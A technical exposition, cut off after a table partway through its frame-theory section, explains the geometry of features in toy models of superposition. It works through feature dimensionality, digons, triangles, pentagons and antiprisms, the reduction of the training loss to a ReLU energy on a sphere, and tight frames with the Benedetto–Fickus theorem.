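# Frame theory, spherical codes and uniform polytopes in toy models of superposition

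## The toy model and the shapes found in it

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a sentence being in French or a photograph containing a floppy ear. Many researchers treat each feature as a direction in the layer's activation space, with the activation vector extending farther along that direction when the feature is stronger. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. This overlap is a leading explanation of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and make networks hard to interpret.

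Superposition is difficult to study in a large network because nobody knows beforehand what the features are. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The overlapping directions were surprisingly orderly, forming opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms.

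Mathematicians know arrangements of this kind from older problems. Tight frames are sets of vectors that cover every direction evenly. Spherical codes are sets of points spaced widely on a sphere, and line packings are sets of lines through a common centre with wide angles between them. The Thomson problem is to find where electrons settle on a sphere when they repel one another. The details of the model determine how much of the networks' geometry these problems explain, and the model is small enough to write out in full.

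### The model and its data

The input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. The density p = 1 − S is the probability that a feature is active. With 400 features and a density of 0.05, for instance, an input has 20 active features on average. In the basic version, the features are independent.

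The network first compresses this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n:

h = Wx

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its column wᵢ is the feature vector of feature i, the direction in which the network stores that feature. If feature i alone is active, h equals xᵢwᵢ; if several features are active, h is the sum of their contributions. The network then tries to recover the original list from h:

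x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, b is a list of n adjustable constants (the biases), and the ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the same matrix is used to compress the input and to recover it, each feature is stored and read back along the same direction, which makes the term "the feature's direction" unambiguous.

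Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a fixed weight on its error. Researchers still use this model almost unchanged. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, keep the architecture and give all features equal importance, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) adopts the same formula.

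### Interference and the Gram matrix

The output depends on W only through the Gram matrix WᵀW, an n-by-n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product wᵢ · wⱼ. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors. An off-diagonal entry is zero when the two vectors are at right angles, positive when the angle between them is smaller than that, and negative when it is larger. Rotating all the vectors together changes none of these entries, so the network's behaviour depends on the shape the vectors form, not its orientation.

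Before the ReLU acts, output i is

|wᵢ|² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features to an output that should reflect only feature i. Suppose only feature j is active, so output i should be zero. If wᵢ · wⱼ is negative, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. If wᵢ · wⱼ is positive, the interference passes through the ReLU and makes output i positive. A negative bias can cancel a small false output, but it also shrinks the correct ones.

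So negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active, but it does when two are active at once. Take two features that share a single dimension, with vectors 1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works out this case for features that are either on (1) or off (0). The network outputs both values correctly unless both features are on. Then h is zero, both outputs are zero, and the squared error is 2. If each feature is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p². Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always outputting zero for the second has an average error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2.

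That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing, since the bias could set the abandoned feature's output to its average value, p. The loss from abandoning the feature then falls to p(1 − p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. Either way, greater sparsity favors the opposite pair.

### Why a linear model stops at m features

This depends on the ReLU. Without it, the output is WᵀWx + b, and perfect recovery would need WᵀW to be the identity matrix, which has rank n, while WᵀW has rank at most m. For equally important, independent features, the bias corrects for the means, and the remaining error is proportional to the squared distance between WᵀW and the identity. Shi and colleagues show that no matrix of rank m brings this squared distance below n − m. Storing m features at right angles and dropping the others already achieves n − m, so overlap can't reduce the error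 further.

For example, with three features in two dimensions, dropping one gives an error of 1. Arranging all three as unit vectors at 120 degrees makes every diagonal entry of the Gram matrix correct, but leaves six off-diagonal entries of −1/2, for a total error of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. Shortening the vectors to a squared length of 2/3 lowers the error to 1, the minimum for this arrangement and the same as for dropping a feature. When importances differ, the tie disappears and the linear model keeps the m most important features regardless of sparsity, much as principal component analysis keeps the directions along which data vary most.

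With the ReLU, sparsity makes a large difference. Elhage and colleagues' opening example is a network with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. On dense data, it stored only the two most important features, at right angles, as the linear model does. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite vectors, and at 90 percent it stored all five as a pentagon.

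### Four hundred identical features

The shapes are easiest to recognize when all the features are alike. For their main geometric experiment, Elhage and colleagues set n = 400 and m = 30, gave every feature an importance of 1, and trained networks at many levels of sparsity. They found that the exact values of n and m mattered little as long as n was much larger than m. Doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored.

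Their first measurement was a crude count. A stored feature has a vector of length close to 1, and an ignored feature has a vector of length close to 0, so the sum of all the squared lengths is roughly the number of features stored. Dividing m by that sum gives the average number of dimensions per feature, which they wrote D*. (The measure suits features of uniform importance; *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which borrows it as a baseline, notes that it was not intended as a general gauge of superposition.)

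D* falls as the features become sparser, but its curve has two unexpected flat stretches, at 1 and 1/2. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* uses the inverse of D*, which is two features per dimension on the second stretch, so 30 dimensions hold about 60 features. Elhage and colleagues looked at the weights there and found that the features form opposite pairs and each pair has its own dimension.

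### Feature dimensionality

An average can hide a mixture, so the next step was to measure each feature separately. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. The 2022 paper has an equivalent formula with |wᵢ|² on top; Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use both. The numerator is the squared overlap of the vector with itself. The denominator adds its squared overlaps with all the others. A feature at right angles to every other feature has Dᵢ = 1, a whole dimension of its own, and every overlap of either sign lowers the value. Stretching or shrinking all the vectors by the same factor leaves Dᵢ unchanged.

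Two opposite vectors make up a digon, also known as an antipodal pair. On a number line they sit at 1 and −1. Their inner product is −1, so each has

D = 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2

An equilateral triangle centred on the origin has its corners at (1/2, √3/2), (1/2, −√3/2) and (−1, 0). Any two of these vectors have the inner product −1/2, so each has

D = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

The tetrahedron is the pyramid with four triangular faces. Four alternate corners of a cube form one: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3 to give it length 1. The inner product of any two of these vectors is −1/3, so D = 1 / (1 + 3/9) = 3/4.

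When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature at every sparsity, the points gathered on a few horizontal lines.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Inner products of unit vectors | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | about 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |
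| Feature not learned | | | | 0 |

The digon, triangle and tetrahedron are simplices, sets of q + 1 equally spread vectors in q dimensions. All their interference is negative, and the ReLU can remove it when only one feature is active. The pentagon's five vectors are 72 degrees apart, so each feature interferes negatively with the two farthest from it but positively with its two neighbours. The square antiprism looks like a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees, so that each upper corner sits above the middle of a lower side. The distance between its two squares can vary, and D is exactly 3/8 at only one distance.

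The table has no row for 1, although the average D* had a flat stretch there. Elhage and colleagues think no line appears at 1 because dense data leaves the network free to use arbitrary directions in place of the individual features. The row for 0 contains features that the network ignores, although nothing in the data distinguishes them from the features it stores. Guo and colleagues saw the same split with 10,000 identical features. In their narrower networks, one group of vectors had lengths of order 1 and the other had lengths near 0.

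### Uniform polytopes and tegum products

A polytope generalizes polygons and flat-faced solids to any number of dimensions. *Tessellations* (2023) defines a polytope as uniform if its facets are uniform and its symmetries carry any corner to any other. The second condition matters most here because it means that each feature vector at a corner has the same set of inner products with the rest, so all the features have the same dimensionality. A uniform polytope therefore appears in the plot as a single line.

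Five points on an ordinary sphere do not fit this pattern. The Thomson solution for five electrons is the triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole. An equatorial point and a pole have different surroundings, so the shape is not uniform. The plot has points at 2/3 and 1/2 but no line at 3/5, the value of D each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally.

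An example from Ivanov and colleagues makes the reason visible. They label the equatorial points rock, paper and scissors, and the poles heads and tails. The Gram matrix is then:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

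The blocks of zeros mean that the triangle and the digon do not interfere with each other. Each feature's dimensionality therefore depends only on its own block, and is 2/3 for each of the three features in the triangle and 1/2 for each of the two in the digon. These add up to 3, the number of dimensions in use.

Geometers call this construction a tegum product. It places two or more shapes, called factors, in subspaces at right angles to one another, all centred on the origin, and takes all their corners together. A pentagonal bipyramid is the tegum product of a pentagon and a digon, so it gives five features a dimensionality of 2/5 and two a dimensionality of 1/2. An equal split of three dimensions among seven features would give each 3/7. The octahedron is the tegum product of three digons, but this decomposition does not show in the plot because an equal split of three dimensions among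 six features also gives each 1/2.

Tegum products may also explain why three-dimensional shapes appear in a network with 30 hidden dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the high-dimensional arrangement is often a tegum product of one-, two- or three-dimensional pieces. They drew each network's features as a graph, with a line between any two that are not at right angles, and the graphs split into small, separate clusters. An active feature can therefore interfere only with the few others in its own cluster.

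A later and larger set of runs supports part of this picture. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks with 1,024 identical features, between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the dimensionalities added up to about m, the algebraic maximum, falling slightly short at high sparsity. This is consistent with separate groups of features filling the space completely, but triangles and pentagons would give the same sum.

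### Reasons for caution

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the geometric structure seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true", and they thought there was a good chance that it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks but called the geometry much more uncertain.

A bug is unlikely to explain the shapes. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the plots for identical features, and Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI produced plots similar to the original ones of feature dimensionality. But they were repeating the same experiment, and its conditions affect how clean the shapes are. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original paper, later added that the structure is often tidier when more features have to fit in the space and when training runs longer.

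Changing the model or the data can produce different shapes. Shi and colleagues describe the catalogue of polytopes as tentative. They point to a related model with a quadratic objective, which tends to form one large overlapping block instead of the small polytopes that the ReLU model forms. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that, with correlated inputs, features form a ring when the bottleneck is very narrow and opposite pairs when it is wider.

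An explanation of the shapes therefore has to show why the dimensionalities are simple fractions, each equal to the number of dimensions in a group divided by the number of features in it. These fractions don't determine the shape, because the eight corners of an ordinary cube also have D = 3/8, yet the networks form the twisted version, the antiprism. Something in the training loss must favour the antiprism over the cube, and must favour digons across a wide range of sparsities in which triangles would also fit. All of these results come from independent, identical features, so a full explanation also has to establish which of them hold when some features matter more than others, occur more often, or tend to occur together.

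## How the training loss becomes an energy between points on a sphere

The training loss is an average error over random inputs, and its definition doesn't involve angles or distances. Sorting the inputs by how many features are active in each reveals the geometry.

### Sorting the inputs

Because the features are independent and each has density p, the chance that one particular set of k features is active, and all the others inactive, is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Grouping the inputs in this way, Elhage and colleagues split the loss into n + 1 terms:

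L = (1 − p)ⁿ L₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L₂ + … + pⁿ Lₙ

Lₖ is the sum of the average errors for all sets of k active features. There is one empty set, n sets with a single feature, and n(n − 1)/2 sets with two.

When every xᵢ is zero, output i is ReLU(bᵢ), so L₀ is the sum of the squares of the positive biases. If no bias is positive, L₀ is zero, and L₁ is the first term that depends on the feature vectors. For small p, the weight of L₁ is roughly p and the weight of L₂ is roughly p². Cutting p by a factor of ten therefore makes the L₂ term about ten times smaller relative to the L₁ term, and later terms shrink even faster. As p approaches zero, the best arrangement has to minimize L₁, and L₂ matters only among arrangements that tie on L₁.

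Whether a density counts as low depends on the number of features. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored five features in two dimensions at a density of 0.05 and got a regular pentagon. About 77 percent of inputs there are blank, 20 percent have one active feature, and 2 percent have more than one, so L₁ dominates. With 400 features at the same density, only about one input in forty million has exactly one active feature, which would seem to make L₁ irrelevant.

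The tegum-product structure can make the approximation accurate even when np is not small. Groups of features at right angles do not interfere, so the loss is a sum of separate losses, one per group, and the same expansion applies to each. For a group of r features, the expansion requires only that rp be small. When p is 0.05, about 97 percent of the inputs that activate a digon activate only one of its two features. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point less formally, noting that the small clusters in their networks make the one-active term more important. Explaining the small groups this way is somewhat circular, because the approximation is accurate only once the groups exist. It shows that small groups are consistent with the theory, but it doesn't explain how a network with 400 features reaches them from a random start.

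### Benefit, interference and the pair cost

Suppose feature i alone is active, with value x. Its own output should be x, and the other n − 1 outputs should be zero. Writing E for the average over x between 0 and 1, the one-active term is

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ E[(x − ReLU(|wᵢ|²x + bᵢ))²] + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ E[ReLU((wᵢ · wⱼ)x + bⱼ)²]

Elhage and colleagues call the two sums feature benefit and interference. With zero bias and an importance of 1, the benefit term for a feature is (1 − |wᵢ|²)²/3. It falls from 1/3 for an ignored feature, whose vector has length zero, to 0 for a feature stored at unit length. The interference sum includes each pair of features twice because either may be the active one.

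All the geometry of the one-active loss is in the interference sum, and its terms have a simple closed form. Let t be the inner product of the two vectors and let b be the bias of the inactive feature, with b at most 0. The unwanted output is ReLU(tx + b). If t is no larger than −b, then tx + b never rises above zero and the pair costs nothing. If t is larger than −b, the output is zero until x reaches −b/t and then climbs in a straight line to t + b at x = 1. Its average square is

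∫ (tx + b)² dx, from x = −b/t to x = 1, which equals (t + b)³ / (3t)

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proves the same formula as part of an exact expression for the loss when every input has exactly one active feature.

At zero bias the pair cost is t²/3 for positive t and 0 for negative t. Summed over all pairs, this is the ReLU energy:

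E(W) = (1/3) Σ_{i≠j} max(0, wᵢ · wⱼ)²

A negative bias sharply reduces the loss from a false output because it removes the output when x is small and shrinks it when x is larger. With t = 0.5 and no bias, the false output rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 1, and the loss is 0.25/3, or 0.083. With b = −0.25, the output stays at zero until x = 0.5 and then rises to only 0.25, which cuts the loss to 0.010, an eighth of its value without the bias.

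### Why a negative bias makes the vectors longer

The bias also applies when the feature is active. A feature stored at unit length with b = −0.25 has the output ReLU(x − 0.25), which is zero for x up to 0.25 and too low by 0.25 above that. The average squared error is 0.052, which offsets much of the reduction in loss from the bias.

Lengthening the vector repairs most of the damage. With a squared length of 1.25, the output at x = 1 is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, which is correct, and smaller values come out only slightly low. Longer vectors also have larger inner products, so some of the interference returns. For two features held at 60 degrees, the costs to each feature are:

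| Squared length | Bias | Inner product | Error when active | Interference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.625 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.041 |

The bias and the extra length together halve the total.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the same compensation for features that are either on or off. For positive α, multiplying W by √α and b by α multiplies every output by α, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). In the paper's example, 50 features are represented in 25 dimensions, and six of the features are active. A bias of −6/7 sets every inactive output to zero, and scaling by 7/3 then brings the active outputs back close to 1.

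With on-off features and only one active, the compensation can be perfect. Let c be the largest inner product between any two of the unit directions, and assume it is positive. If every vector has a squared length of 1/(1 − c) and every feature has a bias of −c/(1 − c), the active output is exactly 1 and no false output rises above zero. This works for any set of distinct directions. Similarly, when one feature is active, the paper's criterion for telling which features are on requires only that each vector's largest positive inner product with another be smaller than its own squared length. In the sparse limit, then, the loss with on-off features would be no lower for a pentagon than for five unevenly spaced directions. But the toy model's features take any value from 0 to 1, and one fixed bias and vector length cannot compensate perfectly at both 0.3 and 1. The choice of a uniform distribution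 for the feature values therefore contributes to the geometry.

Chen and colleagues' formula for the loss includes this imperfect compensation. Writing s for |wᵢ|², the average error of an active feature is

(1/3) [(1 − s)² − 3(1 − s)b + 3b² + b³/s² + b³/s]

for b between −s and 0. They added the pair costs and looked for regular polygons at which the loss has zero slope in every direction.

| Polygon in two dimensions | Length of each vector | Bias |
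|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 1.170 | −0.282 |
| Hexagon | 1.321 | −0.618 |
| Heptagon | 1.448 | −0.967 |

The square has no positive inner products, so it has nothing to filter. The other polygons need a larger bias and longer vectors as their corners get closer together, and as a result they lose small feature values. The pentagon outputs zero for values below about 0.21, and the heptagon for values below about 0.46. Elhage and colleagues described the longer vectors in 2022, but their formula for the length, 1/(1 − b), is only approximate. If b is the amount subtracted, it gives 1.39 for the pentagon instead of 1.17.

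The pentagon's advantage over the square depends largely on adjusting the vector lengths and biases. Suppose five features share two dimensions and exactly one is active at a time. Storing four as a square and ignoring the fifth gives an average loss of 0.0667. A pentagon of unit vectors with zero bias is only slightly better, at 0.0637. With the lengths and biases in the table, Chen and colleagues find a loss of 0.0158 for the pentagon, about a quarter of either figure.

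### Four older criteria

Mathematicians have several established ways to score a set of unit vectors. The table compares the ReLU energy with four of them, where t is the inner product of a pair of vectors. Lower is better for all of them.

| Criterion | Quantity to minimize | Does the sign of t count? | Worst pair or sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU energy at zero bias | Σ max(0, t)² / 3 | Yes | Sum |
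| Line packing | max abs(t) | No | Worst pair |
| Spherical code | max t | Yes | Worst pair |
| Frame potential | Σ t² | No | Sum |
| Thomson problem | Σ 1/√(2 − 2t) | Yes | Sum |

The Thomson formula is the sum of inverse distances, since two unit vectors with inner product t are √(2 − 2t) apart.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows that, for features that average zero, the linear model's reduction in loss is proportional to tr(2A − A²), where A is the Gram matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals twice the sum of the vectors' squared lengths minus the frame potential, which is the sum of all their squared inner products. If the lengths are held at 1, the first term is constant, so minimizing the linear model's loss is the same as minimizing the frame potential.

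Squaring removes the sign, so an inner product of −1 adds as much to the frame potential as an inner product of 1. A digon therefore adds as much as two features stored in the same direction. The two cases are also equivalent in line packing, because opposite vectors lie on the same line. But a digon adds nothing to the ReLU energy, and this is probably the most important difference in the table for the shapes found in trained networks.

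A nonlinear activation doesn't have to treat positive and negative overlaps differently. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and leave out the bias. If one feature is active with value x, the cube turns the interference tx into t³x³, and the squared error is t⁶x⁶. The sign of t has no effect, and small overlaps cause very little error. For sufficiently sparse data and more than about m³ features, they prove that the best achievable reduction in loss is of order pm³, compared with pm when no vectors overlap. Superposition can therefore reduce the loss substantially even in a network where opposite pairs don't help. The ReLU's one-sidedness explains why digons appear, and a network with a different activation might have just as much superposition but quite different shapes.

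The Thomson energy does take account of sign, but it keeps falling as the angle widens, because electrons repel one another at every distance. Two vectors contribute 0.71 at 90 degrees, 0.58 at 120 degrees and 0.5 when they are opposite. The ReLU energy is zero for every angle of 90 degrees or more, so it is the same for many arrangements that have different Thomson energies. As two vectors approach each other, the Thomson energy grows without limit, while the ReLU energy of a pair never exceeds 1/3.

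The other distinction, between the worst pair and the sum, is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Elhage and colleagues point out that the linear model's interference and the coherence used in line packing both measure the size of the same list of inner products. The interference is the sum of their squares, and the coherence is their largest absolute value. The sum can be low despite one bad pair if the rest are good, whereas the worst-pair criteria depend only on the worst pair.

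The ReLU energy is a sum over pairs of points, and a negative bias gives the closest pairs more weight in it. At zero bias, a pair with inner product 0.5 adds 2.8 times as much energy as a pair with inner product 0.3. At a bias of −0.25 it adds 75 times as much, so the closest pairs account for nearly all the interference. For unit vectors, the interference disappears once the negative bias is at least as large in magnitude as the largest signed inner product, which is the quantity a spherical code minimizes. A network that can adjust its biases therefore has an objective between the ReLU energy and that of a spherical code.

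### When the loss is a packing problem

Elhage and colleagues call the resemblance to the Thomson problem vague, but they list conditions under which L₁ becomes an energy between points on a sphere. All features must be equally important, a fixed number must have unit vectors and the rest zero vectors, and the biases must be zero. The benefit term is then constant, so only the ReLU energy is left to minimize. A trained network meets these conditions to varying degrees.

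Equal importance makes the points interchangeable. If importances differ, the loss weights the false output on feature j by Iⱼ, so the same angle between two vectors can add a lot to the loss when one feature is active and little when the other is. There is then no particular reason to expect a symmetrical arrangement to be the best.

Fixing the number of stored features leaves out the possibility that the network ignores some of them. At zero bias, ignoring a feature adds 1/3 to the loss. Storing it at unit length instead adds t²/3 in each direction, or 2t²/3 in total, for each positive inner product t with a stored feature. If the other vectors stay fixed, storing the feature therefore lowers the loss only when the squares of its positive inner products sum to less than 1/2.

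This condition can stop a network from moving to a better shape. If we add a fifth unit vector in the plane of the square, the squares of its positive inner products with the other four sum to 1 wherever it points, so storing the fifth feature produces twice the loss of ignoring it. Shortening the vector doesn't help, because at squared length s the total loss is (1 + s²)/3, which is never below the 1/3 from ignoring the feature. The pentagon is a better arrangement, but to reach it the other vectors or the biases must change too.

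Chen and colleagues saw training runs stall in a similar way. With six features in two dimensions, the loss stayed level for long stretches near known polygons and then dropped suddenly. The hexagon has a lower loss (0.048) than a pentagon with one feature ignored (0.069), but they never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They thought the move might be possible but unlikely at any given step. Gradient descent therefore may not find the arrangement with the lowest energy.

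The conditions of unit length and zero bias are linked, because the vectors lengthen to compensate for the bias. In the one-active limit, digons, triangles and tetrahedra meet both conditions exactly, because unit vectors with zero bias already bring L₁ to zero. The packing problem is only an approximation for the pentagon and the square antiprism, because their vectors do not have unit length. Fixing the length at one and the bias at zero can change the loss by a factor of four, as in the pentagon's figures.

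The expansion also assumed that the features are independent. If they are correlated, the probability of a set of active features is no longer pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and some sets may occur often enough to matter even when each feature is rare. Interference from several active features can also cancel. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that when the inputs vary along no more than m independent directions, even a linear network can arrange the vectors so that inactive features receive no interference. An energy that sums a separate term for each pair cannot represent that cancellation.

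## Tight frames and why each feature gets a simple fraction of a dimension

The ReLU energy is a sum of penalties over pairs of features, but a feature's dimensionality depends on its overlaps with all the other features together. Explaining why that dimensionality is 1/2 or 2/3 therefore requires an object that combines all the vectors. Frame theory, which signal engineers use to design redundant codes, provides such an object.

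### The frame operator

The frame operator is the matrix F = WWᵀ. It has one row and one column for each hidden dimension, while the Gram matrix WᵀW has one for each feature. For a direction u of length 1,

uᵀFu = Σᵢ (wᵢ · u)²

which is the total squared length of the feature vectors along u. A large value means that the features crowd that direction.

For the triangle, the columns of W are the corners, and the rows are (1/2, 1/2, −1) and (√3/2, −√3/2, 0). The squared entries of the first row add up to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 = 3/2, and those of the second to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2. The inner product of the two rows is √3/4 − √3/4 = 0. So F is 3/2 times the identity matrix, and uᵀFu is 3/2 for every direction u, which means the three corners cover the plane evenly.

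A set of vectors with F = λI is a tight frame. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, λ has to be n/m, because the diagonal entries of F add up to the total squared length, n, and all m of them are equal. Mixon, Needham and colleagues (2021), in *Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem*, explain the appeal for engineers. A signal x with m coordinates can be sent as the n numbers wᵢ · x, and the receiver gets it back with

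x = (m/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ · x) wᵢ

An orthonormal basis has the same formula with m/n = 1. The extra vectors of a tight frame add redundancy, which protects against errors. The toy model instead compresses n numbers into m, so the evenness of a tight frame doesn't by itself guarantee that the network can recover any of them.

The frame operator has a practical advantage that Ivanov and colleagues emphasize. Renumbering the features scrambles the Gram matrix, which can hide its blocks of zeros, but leaves F unchanged. The two matrices share their nonzero eigenvalues. (An eigenvector of F is a vector that F only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor.)

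### The Benedetto–Fickus theorem

In symbols, the frame potential is

FP = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The frame potential also equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of F. In 2003 Benedetto and Fickus proved that n unit vectors in m dimensions, with n at least m, have a frame potential of at least n²/m, and that only tight frames reach this value. They also proved that every local minimum of the frame potential is a global one.

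The engineer L. R. Welch had already published the lower bound in 1974, in work on signals for multichannel communications. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives it from the m eigenvalues of F, which add up to n. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal n/m, which gives a bound of m × (n/m)² = n²/m. For the triangle the bound is 9/2, which equals its frame potential of 3 × 1 + 6 × 1/4.

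It is harder to prove that every local minimum is global, and the result is more surprising. Mixon and colleagues contrast it with the Thomson problem, which appears to have exponentially many local minima that are not global. Ambrus (2014) gives a two-step argument in *A short proof for the characterisation of tight frames*.

In the first step, we tilt one vector wᵢ slightly towards a perpendicular unit vector v, which changes the frame potential at the rate 4(Fwᵢ · v). At a minimum of the potential, this rate is zero for every such v, so Fwᵢ must be a multiple of wᵢ. Each vector is therefore an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so the vectors split into mutually orthogonal groups, and each group is a tight frame for the subspace it spans.

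The second step shows that an arrangement with several different eigenvalues is not a minimum. The group with the largest eigenvalue, λ, contains more vectors than the dimensions they span, so some weighted sum Σcᵢwᵢ of them is zero with the cᵢ not all zero. Let v be a vector from a group with a smaller eigenvalue, μ. Tilting each wᵢ towards v by the small angle cᵢδ changes the frame potential, to leading order, by −2δ²(λ − μ)Σcᵢ², which is negative.

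In the rock-paper-scissors example, the digon has eigenvalue 2 and the triangle 3/2, so their five vectors have a frame potential of 4 + 9/2 = 8.5, above the minimum of 25/3 (about 8.33) for five vectors in three dimensions. Tilting heads and tails towards rock by a small angle δ lowers the frame potential by 2δ². But it gives both a positive inner product with rock, so the ReLU energy rises from zero to about 4δ²/3.

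A network that minimized the frame potential would therefore move from this arrangement to a tight frame of five vectors in three dimensions. Each feature would then have dimensionality 3/5, a value missing from the plot for 400 identical features. Trained networks form arrangements that satisfy Ambrus's first step, with every vector an eigenvector of F, but often not the second. The global half of the theorem thus wrongly predicts what the ReLU model does, but the description of the stationary points is very useful.

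### Why the dimensionalities add up to at most m

The denominator of the dimensionality formula, Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², is the same as wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)

To bound the sum of these values, compare each one with the leverage score of the vector,

ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ

where F⁺ undoes F on the space that the feature vectors span and is zero at right angles to that space. The leverage score is 1 for a vector that no combination of the others can produce, and lower for one that the others can replace. The scores have a fixed total:

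Σᵢ ℓᵢ = tr(F⁺F) = rank(W) ≤ m

The trace equals the rank because F⁺F is the projection onto the space that the vectors span, and the trace of a projection is the dimension of the space it projects onto.

The link between Dᵢ and ℓᵢ is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (a · b)² ≤ |a|²|b|², with equality only when a and b are parallel. Take a to be the square root of F applied to wᵢ, and b the square root of F⁺ applied to wᵢ. The two square roots cancel in the inner product, leaving a · b = |wᵢ|², so

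|wᵢ|⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁺wᵢ)

Dividing both sides by wᵢᵀFwᵢ gives Dᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ. Adding up over all features gives

Σᵢ Dᵢ ≤ rank(W) ≤ m

Shi and colleagues credit this bound to Scherlis and colleagues, who in 2022 studied the same quantity under the name of capacity.

The sum reaches the rank only if Dᵢ = ℓᵢ for every feature. Then a and b are parallel for each feature, so Fwᵢ = λwᵢ for some λ. This is the condition from Ambrus's first step. For unit vectors, the arrangements whose Dᵢ sum to the rank are exactly the stationary points of the frame potential.

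The inequality is easier to see from the eigenvalues. A feature vector's squared length may be split among several eigenspaces. Dᵢ is the squared length divided by the average eigenvalue, weighted by each eigenspace's share. The leverage score is the squared length times the average of 1/λ, with the same weights. When more than one eigenvalue is involved, the average of the reciprocals exceeds the reciprocal of the average, so the leverage score exceeds Dᵢ.

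Two unit vectors at 60 degrees show the loss. F has eigenvalue 3/2 along the direction halfway between them and 1/2 along the perpendicular direction. Each vector has three quarters of its squared length in the first direction and a quarter in the second, so the average eigenvalue is 5/4 and D is 4/5. Each leverage score is 1, but the two dimensionalities add up to only 1.6, although the vectors span two dimensions. If the vectors are at right angles instead, both eigenvalues are 1 and the dimensionalities add up to 2.

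### From eigenvectors to fractions

Suppose the sum does reach m. The features then split into orthogonal groups by eigenvalue, and within each group F acts as λ times the identity. Let a group have r vectors, all with squared length a, spanning q dimensions. The squared lengths add up to ra, and they must also add up to λq, so λ = ra/q. Each feature's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = a/λ = q/r

If the vectors in a group differ in length, the longer ones get larger shares, which matters when features differ in importance. With equal lengths, each feature's share is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, as the plot seemed to show.

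| Shape | Features r | Dimensions q | Eigenvalue for unit vectors | D of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5/2 | 2/5 |

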